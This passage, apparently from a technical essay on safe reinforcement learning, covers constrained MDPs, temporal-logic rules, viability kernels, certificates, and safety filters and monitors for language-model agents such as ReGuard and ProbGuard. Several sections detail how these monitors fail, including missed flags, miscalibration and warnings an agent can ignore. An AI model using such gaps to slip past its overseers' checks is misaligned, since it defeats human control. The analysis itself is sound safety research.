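Among the plant's three controllers, always-fast earns 0.525 more than sensor-following but has a 4.95-percentage-point higher chance of failure. The two are therefore equally good when the penalty for a failure is 0.525/0.0495, or about 10.6. Always-fast is best below that penalty, sensor-following is best from there up to about 539, and always-slow is best above that.

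No penalty on risk makes the mixture with exactly 1% risk the only best policy. At a penalty of 10.6, every mixture of the two controllers has the same score, including always-fast, whose risk is more than five times the limit. A designer who found the right penalty and then picked any policy with the highest score could therefore end up with an unsafe one. The post on constrained MDPs compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but only random play is safe if the opponent can respond.

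Training methods therefore adjust the penalty weight and the policy together. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual approach, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the weight. The weight tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and to fall otherwise. In the post's simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, the policy settled at the right mixture of actions when the weight changed faster than the policy. When the policy changed faster, as in most of the papers the post's author had seen, it kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other.

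Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, likewise warns that Lagrangian and penalty methods often oscillate or satisfy the limits only weakly. The underlying theory is sound. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves that, under suitable conditions, the linear programme for the constrained problem and the dual programme for the Lagrange multipliers have the same optimal value. But this result holds for the exact solution and does not extend to a training run that stops early.

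### Penalties without limits, and limits without solutions

A designer might instead set the penalty by hand. With a penalty of 15 per failure, sensor-following is the best of the three controllers. If an upgrade then doubles the value of output, the penalty at which sensor-following and always-fast tie rises from 10.6 to 21.2. Always-fast becomes the best controller, and the chance of failure rises from 0.45% to 5.4%. A 1% limit on the chance of failure would have ruled out always-fast both before and after the upgrade.

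A finite penalty can therefore produce the right behaviour, and in a small problem like this one it can even ensure that the agent never takes the risk, but the designer has to know in advance how much the agent could gain by taking it. That is hard to know for a system that will face new tasks and new tools. An enormous penalty removes the need to estimate that gain, but it may make the agent too cautious, as with the always-slow controller.

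A hard limit has the opposite weakness, because it may be impossible to meet. Suppose the owner needs an average output of 4.5 over three steps with no risk of failure. As with absolute priority for safety, the controller can run the plant fast only once, so its average output can be at most 4.

The problem is worse with real equipment. If even a normal plant had a one-in-a-million chance of failing at either speed, no controller could meet a requirement of "never". The constraint would reject a controller with that risk along with one that breaks the plant in 5.4% of runs, whereas a penalty would still rank them. In training, the Lagrange multiplier would grow without bound. Designers therefore need a rule for this case, such as permitting a small probability of failure instead of zero, or minimising the violation before considering output. I would not count this against constraints as such,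 because it is often useful to learn that no policy meets a requirement, particularly before anyone builds the system.

### The same limit over a longer run

A limit on the chance of failure means little unless it specifies a time horizon. The sensor-following controller's total risk stays just under the 1% limit for five steps, then reaches 1.28% on the sixth. It rises to 24% by step 100 and 94% by step 1,000. Over an unlimited horizon the plant fails with probability 1, because a few unlucky steps are always enough to make a working plant fail, and such a run eventually occurs.

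The chance of failure is at most 0.3% at each step. The survey by Wachi and colleagues includes a formulation that limits the risk at each step. If the regulator had used it with a limit of 1%, the controller would have complied even though the plant was certain to fail. Discounting the cost can also hide the problem. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted cost of this certain failure is only about 0.024, so the controller would satisfy a limit of 0.03.

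To keep the total risk below 1% forever, a controller has to stop taking risks before they add up to 1%. For example, it could follow its sensor for five steps and then run the plant slow permanently.

### Requirements about order and timing

Many safety rules concern the order of events, such as getting approval before making a payment. *Linear temporal logic* is a language for writing them precisely. Its formulas start from simple facts about a single step, such as "the agent makes a payment", and join them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Subramani and colleagues list four further operators, which refer to time:

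- *Next* ($\bigcirc p$): $p$ is true at the next step.
- *Always* ($\square p$): $p$ is true now and at every later step.
- *Eventually* ($\Diamond p$): $p$ is true now or at some later step.
- *Until* ($p\ \mathcal{U}\ q$): $q$ becomes true at some point, and $p$ is true at every step before that.

The approval rule for an agent that handles money could be

$$\neg\text{pay}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \text{approved}.$$

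This formula is slightly too strong, because "until" requires the approval to arrive. If the manager refuses, an agent that correctly pays nothing still violates the formula. The designer can fix this by adding "or never pay", which gives $(\neg\text{pay}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{approved}) \lor \square\neg\text{pay}$. Writing the rule formally helps the designer find this kind of mistake, which is easy to miss in English.

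A rule against leaking data could forbid external email at any time after the agent has read a confidential file:

$$\square(\text{read confidential} \rightarrow \square\neg\text{external email}).$$

To check this rule, a monitor needs to record only whether the agent has read such a file, and it can identify a violation the moment it happens. But no finite record can prove a violation of a rule such as "the agent eventually unlocks every file it locks", because however long a file has stayed locked, the agent might still unlock it later. Operators usually want a deadline, such as ten steps, rather than "eventually".

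Each formula is either true or false of a whole trajectory. Because trajectories are random, the designer can limit the probability of breaking a formula, for example by requiring $\Pr(\tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi) \ge 0.99$. For the plant, the formula "always not failed" holds with probability 1 under always-slow and with probability 0 under sensor-following. A formula about one trajectory still can't express what operators *could* have done, so it can't express the requirement that they can always shut the system down.

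### Constraints on the paths of AI agents

Agnihotri's thesis applies constrained optimisation to language models, training them to maximise one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above chosen thresholds. It includes experiments on assistant and summarisation tasks, some with phi-1.5, a small model from 2023. The thresholds apply to averages, so a model can meet them and still occasionally write a very harmful reply.

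Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules for the whole path that an agent takes through a task. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an agent that does one and then the other may leak data. Ordinary access controls allow or block each action regardless of what came before, while written instructions to the model only make bad paths less likely. They propose instead a function that estimates the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation. The organisation then keeps the expected violations across all its agents within a bound.

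Considering the whole organisation helps with violations that no single agent commits. In one of their examples, a bank's advisory agent has seen confidential deal data and delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they breach an information barrier that the bank has to maintain.

Kaptein and colleagues state that their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and they list the calibration of risk as an open problem. If the function estimates a 0.1% chance of a leak when the true chance is 5%, the organisation will exceed its bound fiftyfold while recording that it has complied. A bound on expected violations also limits only the average, so it allows rare runs with very many violations. Unless the organisation weights violations by severity, a disastrous leak counts the same as a trivial breach.

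In *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026), a policy is admissible only if both its probability of violating the constraints and its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in its worst outcomes, stay below set thresholds. Admissible policies are then compared by expected utility. These quantities are estimated from simulated trajectories. In the worked example, conditions start out normal but have a 2% chance of turning permanently bad at each of 20 steps. An aggressive policy earns slightly more in normal conditions but takes a one-off loss of 10 when they turn bad. A trajectory counts as a violation if its total payoff is −40 or lower.

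The two policies have similar expected utilities, 8.75 for the aggressive one and 8.87 for the cautious one, but the aggressive policy violates the constraint in 7.8% of runs and the cautious one in 2.0%. The example shows that policies with similar averages can differ in the tail, but it is very weak evidence about AI systems because the 200,000 simulated runs estimate numbers that follow from the set-up. The aggressive policy violates the constraint if conditions turn bad in any of the first four steps ($1 - 0.98^4 = 7.8\%$), and the cautious one only if they turn bad in the first.

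With a real agent, nobody knows the probabilities in advance, and Duffey accepts that every result depends on the generator of simulated scenarios. A strict limit also takes many runs to test. To show with 95% confidence that an agent violates a rule in fewer than 0.1% of runs, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a violation, and the runs have to resemble the agent's actual work.

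Somebody also has to choose the thresholds, which Duffey treats as institutional decisions rather than moral facts. Dobbe and colleagues go further and argue that mathematics alone can't settle what counts as safe, because the people affected by a system may disagree about which harms matter and how to compare them. For the cooling plant, raising the limit from 0.45% to 1% gives the owner at most 0.08 more units of output every three steps. The neighbours as well as the owner should have a say in whether that gain is worth the extra risk.

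## Proving and enforcing a constraint while the system runs

A rule such as "never go over the edge" doesn't specify when a controller has to act. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a flight of stairs in a deterministic system. At each step, its controller can lower the speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, up to a maximum of four, and the cart then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. With five cells of floor left and a speed of four, the cart has not yet broken the rule, but it will fall whatever the controller does. Even under full braking it needs six cells to stop, because it moves three cells, then two, then one.

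### Safe states and doomed states

The *safe set* is the set of states the designer requires the system to stay in, here every state with the cart still on the floor. A set is *forward invariant* under a policy if a system that starts in it stays there forever. The safe set often isn't forward invariant under any policy, because it includes doomed states like the one above. The engineer therefore looks for the *viability kernel*, the largest part of the safe set from which some policy can keep the system safe forever.

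One way to find it is by elimination. Start with the safe set and remove every state from which all available actions lead outside. Some of the remaining states may now have no way to stay inside, so remove those too, and repeat until nothing changes. For the cart, this table gives the number of cells it needs in front of it after each round:

| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
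| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A fourth round removes nothing. The kernel consists of the states with at least $v(v-1)/2$ cells left, where $v$ is the speed.

A similar calculation shows how close the system will come to failure. Let $\ell_F(x)$ be a *failure margin*, a number that is negative if the system has failed and otherwise measures its distance from failure. For the cart this is the number of cells left. The *safety value* $W$ is the smallest margin on the rest of the trajectory, if the controller does everything it can to keep that margin large:

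$$W(x) = \min\Big\{\ell_F(x),\ \max_a W(f(x,a))\Big\}.$$

The calculation starts from $W = \ell_F$ and repeats until $W$ stops changing. The kernel is the set where $W \ge 0$. At a speed of four, $W$ is −1 with five cells left and 0 with six. The recursion resembles Bellman's, but it keeps the worst value over time instead of adding up rewards, so a long safe stretch can't make up for one failure.

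A cart that never moves satisfies this criterion perfectly. *Reach-avoid* analysis therefore adds a target, with a margin $\ell_T$ that is zero or more inside it:

$$R(x) = \min\Big\{\ell_F(x),\ \max\big\{\ell_T(x),\ \max_a R(f(x,a))\big\}\Big\}.$$

This calculation starts from the states in the target and works outward. $R(x) \ge 0$ means that some policy reaches the target without failing on the way, but it doesn't rule out failure afterwards. If the target is a doorway two cells before the stairs, a cart that passes through it at speed four counts as a success even though it then falls. The designer can prevent this by defining the target as standing still in the doorway.

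If there are disturbances, an engineer who wants certainty has to assume the worst one at every step, which usually makes the kernel smaller. In the cooling plant, the kernel is the whole safe set (the normal and hot states), because running slow never breaks a working plant. Under the sensor-following controller, however, every working state can eventually lead to failure, so no part of the safe set is forward invariant. We cannot prove that this controller never breaks the plant, but we can still prove an upper limit on the probability that it does so within a given time.

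### Certificates for systems with chance

A *certificate* for such a system is a function $V$ that gives each state a number. The number must never be negative, it must be at least 1 for a failed system, and its expected value must rise by at most $c$ in a single step:

$$\sum_{s'} K(s' \mid s)\, V(s') \le V(s) + c \quad \text{for every } s.$$

If these conditions hold, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps}) \le V(\text{start}) + kc.$$

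The proof starts by bounding the expected value of $V$ after $k$ steps, which is at most $V(\text{start}) + kc$. A failed plant stays failed, so $V$ is at least 1 at step $k$ if the plant has failed by then, and at least zero otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability that the plant has failed by step $k$. If the system can recover from failure, we apply the same argument to a copy that stops at its first failure.

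For the sensor-following controller, let $V$ be 0 for both normal pairs, 0.112 for (H, ok), 0.005 for (H, hot) and 1 for F. The dangerous pair is (H, ok), from which the plant has a 10% chance of failing on the next step, so it gets a number slightly above 0.1. The transition table gives the expected values:

| Present pair | $V$ now | Expected $V$ after one step | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (N, ok) | 0 | 0.00314 | 0.00314 |
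| (N, hot) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (H, ok) | 0.112 | 0.11413 | 0.00213 |
| (H, hot) | 0.005 | 0.00785 | 0.00285 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The largest rise is 0.00314, so we can take $c = 0.00314$. Starting from (N, ok), the chance of failure within three steps is at most $0 + 3 \times 0.00314$, or 0.94%. The exact figure is 0.45%. The certificate therefore proves that the controller meets a 1% limit over three steps, although the controller in fact meets that limit over five.

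Checking a certificate doesn't require following a trajectory. Each row concerns a single step, but the conclusion covers any number of steps. However, the bound can be loose. At 100 steps it is 31%, when the exact figure is 24%, and from step 319 it exceeds 100% and is useless.

If $c = 0$, the expected value of $V$ never rises, which makes $V$ a *supermartingale*, and $V(\text{start})$ bounds the probability that the plant ever fails. For a controller that always runs slow, we can set $V$ to 1 for a failed plant and 0 otherwise, which proves that a working plant never fails. No such $V$ gives a useful bound for the sensor-following controller, because its plant eventually fails with probability 1 and $V(\text{start})$ would therefore have to be at least 1.

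### Finding certificates with neural networks

In a small model, the conditions on $V$ and $c$ are linear inequalities, so linear programming can find the best values. For models with many continuous variables, engineers increasingly train a neural network to serve as the certificate.

Most of this work uses *barrier certificates*, which Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced in 2004. In the simplest kind, a function $B$ is at most 0 for every starting state and above 0 for every unsafe state, and every step from a state where $B \le 0$ leads to another such state. The states with $B \le 0$ therefore form a forward invariant set. For a cart that always brakes, $B = v(v-1)/2 - d$ works, where $d$ is the number of cells left, because braking leaves $B$ unchanged.

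To train a network as $B$, an engineer samples states and penalises the network wherever it breaks one of the conditions. A penalty of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states, so a separate verification step has to check the states in between. One method uses a logical solver to search for counterexamples and adds any it finds to the training data. Another uses a dense grid of samples and a limit on how fast the functions can change between them. Both need a very large amount of computation when there are many variables. With 100 variables, a grid with only two points per variable has about $10^{30}$ points.

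Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, avoid this for *monotone* systems, in which raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Traffic can behave this way, since adding cars to one stretch of road doesn't reduce the number further on. They also require that states be unsafe because there is too much of something, and build the network so that $B$ rises with its inputs. They divide the states into boxes. Within each box, the highest corner then leads to the highest next value of $B$, so they need to check only corners. If the penalty at these corners reaches zero, the network is a valid certificate.

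Their method handles much larger systems than the two older ones. On a population model with two variables, all three methods succeeded. With three variables, neither older method converged within 12 hours, while theirs certified a 100-variable version in 10 seconds with 107 samples. The largest system they certified was a network of 13,659 oscillators, in 13 minutes. But the number of boxes can still become very large. A traffic model with two variables needed 103,000 boxes when the certificate had to hold step by step. For the 1,000-variable version, they used a weaker condition, which requires $B$ to stay low at the next step only after 50,000 consecutive low values.

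Alavi and colleagues respond to the objection that their method is narrow by pointing out that any dynamical system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. That theorem establishes only that such an embedding exists, and the systems they certify are already monotone. I see no useful way to order the contexts of a language-model agent so that its dynamics are monotone. Their certificates also cover the worst case over a set of inputs rather than giving probabilities.

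Sampling whole runs requires much weaker assumptions. Curcio and colleagues train a neural controller on a set of scenarios, test it on random new ones, add any failures to the training set and retrain. They stop when a controller passes well over 1,000 scenarios in a row, which gives 99% confidence that it violates the specification in at most 1% of scenarios. They also applied the test, checking only safety, to 25 publicly available controllers for four simulated robots, and 19 failed.

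They describe their humanoid robot as guaranteed never to fall, but their certificate allows a fall in one run in 100. The 99% confidence applies only to a single test, so if the training loop produces ten bad controllers in turn, the chance that at least one passes by luck can approach 10%.

### The safety filter

An engineer can put a *safety filter* between an agent and its environment instead of proving that the particular agent is safe. For each action the agent proposes, the filter predicts the next state and checks whether it lies in the viability kernel. If it does, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a recovery action that keeps the system in the kernel.

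Suppose the cart has five cells left and a speed of three, and the agent proposes to keep that speed. The cart would then have two cells left but need three to stop, so the filter brakes instead. This leaves three cells at speed two, from which the cart needs only one to stop. If the filter had only blocked the agent's command and let the cart continue at its current speed, the cart could no longer have stopped in time.

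If the system starts in the kernel and every action passes through the filter, it stays in the kernel whatever the agent proposes. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works. This is its main appeal for AI safety, because nobody can yet understand a large neural network well enough to prove much about it directly. But the engineer still needs the right state, failure set and transition rule.

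With a noisy sensor, the filter has to use a belief about the state instead of the state itself. After the cooling plant's first fast step and an "ok" reading, the plant is hot with probability 2.7%, so another fast step has a 0.27% chance of breaking it. After a "hot" reading, a slow step and then an "ok" reading, a fast step has a 0.56% chance of breaking it. A filter with a limit of 0.3% per step would allow the fast step in the first case and replace it in the second.

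### Recovery instead of refusal

Most safeguards for language models classify text as acceptable or harmful and block what is harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that this fails for agents, because the harm may come several steps after a harmless-looking action, and because an agent that stops acting can also cause an accident. They replace the classifier with a safety filter called ReGuard.

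The filter receives text, such as a description of a car's surroundings or the contents of a web page, rather than the true state of the world. Its state is a language model's internal encoding of that text, but the failure margin comes from the simulator. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge for the car, and the budget minus the basket total for a shopping agent.

A language model with one billion parameters was fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to make its score for each possible next token approximate the safety value of choosing that token. A negative score predicts failure even if the best recovery follows. The same network therefore provides both the monitor and the recovery actions.

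In the driving task, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and at each step the filter chooses between left, right and straight on. It first drove the car by itself:

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on an AI judge's view of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
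| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 31.7% | 68.2% |

So the text preserves most of what the driver needs to know, and training on consequences helps a lot. The untrained models are from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 had little time to reason, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's models would do.

ReGuard gave the highest success rate when used as a filter on each of three other language models. Pandya and colleagues compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. Adding a good recovery policy to this classifier barely helped, because the classifier recognised failure only one step ahead. By then the system had often left the kernel and could no longer recover.

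The other tests are weaker evidence. In the shopping task, the filter had to bring a basket's total below $50 by removing up to five items. It succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, but so did GPT-4o without any training. In the last task, the filter gave spoken-style advice to a language model simulating a driver. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, but the filter was told the correct manoeuvre and only had to phrase it persuasively.

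ReGuard's most worrying result is that its monitor failed to flag 44% of the actions it most needed to stop, which were those from which ReGuard's own recovery policy went on to fail.

Changes to the recursion may also make the sign of the safety value unreliable. When outcomes are random, Pandya and colleagues average the safety value over possible next states. An action with a 90% chance of a margin of 1 and a 10% chance of a margin of −1 then scores 0.8, so it counts as safe even though it can fail. This doesn't affect the driving task, where the physics is deterministic, but it would affect an agent on the open internet.

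They also discount the future, because standard learning methods may not converge otherwise. Suppose a system that is bound to fail has a margin of 1 until it fails, when the margin becomes −1. With their discount factor of 0.99, its value is positive if the failure is about 69 or more steps away. The filter would then let the agent continue for a while, perhaps until it can no longer recover.

### Estimating the risk from past runs

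*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that a person can read. An expert writes a few yes-or-no statements about the situation, and the state is the list of their truth values. For a household robot, the statements might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "it has been away too long". The failure set contains every state in which the stove is on and the agent has been out of the kitchen too long.

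They then record runs of the agent and count how often each state follows each other state. If the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, that transition has a probability of about 17%. They add one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that a transition missing from the runs doesn't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain like the cooling plant's table. A standard program uses it to calculate the chance of staying safe from each state. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

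In a simulated household, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini produced these results:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent below 90% was safer and more useful than stopping it below 50%. Stopping it below 90% gave the fewest unsafe runs, but largely because this kept the agent from doing its work. The agent can ignore a warning, so ProbGuard in warning mode is weaker than a true safety filter, which replaces the agent's action.

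The other test used Apollo, a self-driving system that isn't based on a language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation in advance in all seven scenarios. One warning came 38.7 seconds before a collision, but it used a threshold of 70%, at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 30% there were no false alarms, and the warnings came between 15.8 seconds and a hundredth of a second ahead, with three of the seven under a second. The monitor needs about a tenth of a second to compute, so the shortest warning would arrive too late.

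Wang and colleagues compare these warnings with those of REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how far a car is from breaking a rule. REDriver gave no advance warning in three scenarios at its loosest setting and usually warned later than ProbGuard. But it is hard to know which monitor is better without REDriver's false-alarm rate on the same safe runs, because a monitor can warn earlier by warning more often.

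### When the model is learned or chosen by hand

The cart's state, failure set and transition rule come from simple mechanics. For a language-model agent, engineers have to learn or choose all three, and an error in any of them can invalidate a guarantee. This is the main objection to applying control theory to such agents, and it affects ReGuard and ProbGuard in different ways.

An incomplete state groups together situations with different risks, as happens when the cooling plant's controller stores only its last reading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no statements may omit delayed effects or relevant history, which could bias the estimates. ReGuard's learned encoding may retain more, but nobody can inspect it to see what it omits.

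The failure set is easy to define for a $50 budget and much harder to define for a conversation. "Be empathetic" has no obvious margin, and a conversation can go wrong gradually even if each reply is acceptable. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, apply the same control framework to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. A second model, the observer, checks each proposed reply against outside constraints and can block it, have the first model write another or redirect the conversation. The researchers concede that their framework gives no absolute guarantee, because its estimates of the state are uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into tests. They claim only that it lets designers approximate and audit limits on behaviour.

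ProbGuard learned each chain's transition probabilities from 30 runs, few enough to miss most rare dangers. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to be 95% confident that the estimated chance of staying safe is within ten percentage points of the truth. A stronger guarantee would take up to 100,000 runs in the household tasks. They say that the monitor was useful in practice with far fewer runs, and that they were testing it rather than certifying it. They add that even the full number of runs would cover only estimation errors, not a badly chosen state.

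The counts describe one agent in one environment, as the cooling plant's table does. If the developer upgrades the language model, the old runs no longer show how the agent and environment will behave together. The monitor's warnings also change the agent's behaviour, but ProbGuard doesn't update its chain while the agent runs.

Pandya and colleagues say that their method, like most systems based on deep learning, has no formal guarantees, and that existing safeguards that flag and block have none either. Their method approximates the best possible safe controller, and an engineer could add a statistical guarantee afterwards by testing the trained filter on new runs. They also acknowledge that training needs a simulator that reliably reports safety outcomes, which many uses of agents lack, and that each filter covers only one fixed safety requirement.

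These replies convince me that the filters should be used, but they don't restore the proof. A monitor that reduces unsafe runs from 41% to 14% is well worth having, and so is a filter that acts early enough to recover, but neither gives a regulator grounds to accept that an agent meets a 1% limit.

### Stability conditions

Filters check actions one at a time, but an agent can also cause problems by too frequently changing how it chooses actions. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) looks for conditions under which the coupled system remains *stable*, meaning that it returns to its intended operating point after a disturbance. The paper distinguishes five levels of agency. At the lowest, the agent follows a fixed policy. At successively higher levels, it can also adjust its parameters, switch between strategies or tools, rearrange its workflow, and revise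 its goals.

Each of these powers can undermine stability, even if every strategy is stable by itself. Suppose a deviation shrinks at a rate $\kappa$ while the agent changes nothing, but each switch of strategy can multiply it by up to $\nu$. To guarantee stability, the switches must be more than $\ln \nu / \kappa$ apart on average. (Strictly, $\kappa$ and $\nu$ apply to a function that measures the deviation, much as a certificate measures danger.) If $\kappa$ is 0.5 per second and $\nu$ is 2, the average gap must exceed 1.4 seconds. If slow tool calls reduce the effective rate to 0.3 per second, the gap must exceed 2.3 seconds, so an agent that waits longer for information has to switch strategies less often.

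The general condition adds up all such effects:

$$\kappa > L_\theta \rho + L_d \eta + \beta \bar{\tau} + \frac{\ln \nu_\sigma}{\tau_\sigma} + \frac{\ln \nu_c}{\tau_c}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the fastest rate at which the agent adjusts its parameters, $\eta$ the fastest rate at which it revises its goals, and $\bar{\tau}$ the longest total delay. The average times between changes of strategy and of workflow are $\tau_\sigma$ and $\tau_c$, and $\nu_\sigma$ and $\nu_c$ are the largest factors by which one such change can multiply the deviation. The constants $L_\theta$, $L_d$ and $\beta$ measure how sensitive the system is to each effect. Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget, because a designer who allows faster learning has to reduce delays or switching. A simple way to limit switching is to have the agent adopt a new strategy only if it looks better by a clear margin.

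In a simulation with two variables and two stable modes, the switching condition required an average of at least 1.30 seconds between switches. The system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds, so the condition was only slightly too cautious. This is a fair check of the mathematics, but the simulated system is very different from a language-model agent. Eslami and Yu accept that the constants may be hard to bound for such agents, and leave the ambiguity of language out of their analysis.

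The theorem behind the full budget also has a problem as stated, because its assumptions conflict unless the agent's adjustable parameters are all zero. It assumes a function that is positive whenever those parameters differ from zero, and requires this function to shrink as the plant and the agent's memory evolve with the parameters fixed. But when the parameters are fixed at nonzero values, the function has a positive minimum and can't shrink below it. The theorem for parameter changes and switching alone avoids this by measuring only the plant's deviation, and the same repair would probably work for the full budget.

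A stable system can still be unsafe. A purchasing agent whose spending always returns to the planned level is stable, but it may have exceeded its budget on the way. The stability condition is more useful as a warning about systems with several agents. One team may control how fast a model learns, another how long its tools take, and a third how often a supervisor changes the plan. Each team can keep to a reasonable limit while the total exceeds what the stability condition allows, and no team can detect this by examining only its own part of the system.

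## Inferring goals and beliefs from a system's behaviour

So far we have started with an objective and an environment and looked for a policy that suits them. Developers of a trained system already have the policy and want to know what it aims at. If they knew the system's goals and beliefs, they could predict what it will do in untested situations.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting behaviour. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what a system will do from its parts and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* ignores the parts, treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to act on them. People playing chess against a computer take the intentional stance when they expect it to capture an undefended queen, even though they can't follow its calculations.

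For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and does so better than the physical stance. A lectern doesn't qualify, because we can predict that it will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to. Writers disagree about simple machines such as thermostats and guided torpedoes. Some count them as agents, while others reply that they only behave as if they were. As part of a research programme on "as-if" agency, McGregor and colleagues ask what it means mathematically to treat a system as if it were an agent, whether or not it is one.

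### A goal the agent can't see itself reach

The framework describes a system only by its outward behaviour. An observer, the theorist, knows this behaviour completely, including how the system would respond to inputs it has never received. The theorist then looks for a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that sends the system an observation at each step and also emits a signal, "success" or "nothing", which the system never receives. The goal is to make success happen at least once, and further successes make no difference.

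Let $S(\pi, \varepsilon)$ be the probability of at least one success when policy $\pi$ acts in teleo-environment $\varepsilon$. The theorist may read the system as pursuing the goal in $\varepsilon$ if no other policy does better there:

$$S(\pi, \varepsilon) \ge S(\pi', \varepsilon) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

Suppose a robot turns left at a junction. A theorist could imagine an environment where a charger is on the left and the robot succeeds by reaching it, or one where an exit is on the left and the robot succeeds by leaving the building. Each interpretation combines a goal with a belief about where things are. Neither imagined environment has to match the real building, because the robot may be wrong about its surroundings.

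Any system can be interpreted as acting optimally for some goal and belief about its environment. If success is impossible in the imagined environment, all policies score zero, so every policy is optimal and the interpretation gives no information about the system. A goal and belief are more informative if they *specify* the behaviour, meaning that only one policy is optimal for them. McGregor and colleagues prove that some teleo-environment (a goal paired with an imagined environment) specifies a policy exactly when the policy is deterministic.

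Random policies can't be specified. A policy that tosses a coin at some step is a mixture of two others, one for each result of the toss, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. One of the two must do at least as well as the mixture, so the mixture can't be the only best policy.

For the converse, suppose the cooling plant's sensor-following controller is in an environment that sends random readings and gives a 75% chance of success at each step, as long as the controller has followed its rule so far. After one departure from the rule, success becomes impossible. The sensor-following controller is certain to succeed eventually. A controller that always departs from the rule at the third step has only three chances, so it fails with probability 1/64. Any other departure that could ever occur also carries some risk of failure, so only the original policy is optimal. The chance of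 success must stay below 100% at each step, because once success was guaranteed, the controller could do anything afterwards and still be optimal.

This construction works for any deterministic system, from a chess engine to a clock. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of no-go theorem. Checking whether a deterministic system's behaviour is optimal for some task cannot show whether the system is an agent, because every deterministic system passes. Two teleo-environments that specify the same policy can also have nothing else in common. This ambiguity is much greater than in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which starts from known preferences and leaves only the scale and zero point of the utility open.

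### Beliefs that depend on the goal

The beliefs a theorist attributes to a system should change sensibly when the system receives new information. McGregor and colleagues find that the right update in their framework differs slightly from the ordinary Bayesian one.

Suppose a ship in distress needs the coastguard to receive one message, but the ship's radio can't pick up replies. Its first message has a 90% chance of getting through. If it does, the coastguard moves to channel A to take further details. If it doesn't, the coastguard stays on channel B. A second message is certain to arrive if the ship sends it on the channel the coastguard is using. The ship should send it on B, because the second message matters only if the first one failed. Using B raises the chance of success to 100%, while using A leaves it at 90%.

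What does the ship believe just before it sends the second message? An ordinary Bayesian update puts the coastguard on channel A with probability 90%. But a ship that believed this, and wanted a message to get through from now on, would use A. To match what the ship does, the theorist has to condition on one more thing, which the ship never observed:

$$b'(x') = \Pr(x' \mid \text{observation, action, no success yet}).$$

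This puts the coastguard on B with certainty. McGregor and colleagues call the rule *value-laden filtering*, because the goal affects the update. They prove that a policy that is optimal among all policies for a teleo-environment remains optimal for the updated environment, even if the first attempt actually succeeded.

The theorist can also keep the ordinary update and change the goal, so that only the first message to arrive counts as a success. The ship's policy is still optimal, because although the ship is 90% confident after the update that the coastguard is on A, it would gain nothing by sending another message there. The theorist can therefore describe the same ship as certain that its message failed or as fairly confident that it arrived, and observing the ship's behaviour cannot show which description is correct.

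### When memory is limited

The theorem about updating can fail for a system that is optimal only within a limited class, such as machines with little memory. The absent-minded driver, who wants the second exit but can't remember passing the first, does best by tossing a fair coin at each exit. After the driver passes the first exit, the updated problem is to take the next one. Exiting with probability 0.9 would now be better than tossing a fair coin, but the driver still tosses the coin. The theorist can therefore attribute the original problem to the driver at the start, but not the updated problem one exit later. The link with determinism also fails here, because tossing a fair coin is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory.

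The failure can occur without randomness. McGregor and colleagues also describe a deterministic machine with $n$ memory states that has to make a special opening move and then copy each of $n$ possible signals. It needs one state for the opening move, so it can't copy every signal. After that move, a machine that copied almost perfectly would do better.

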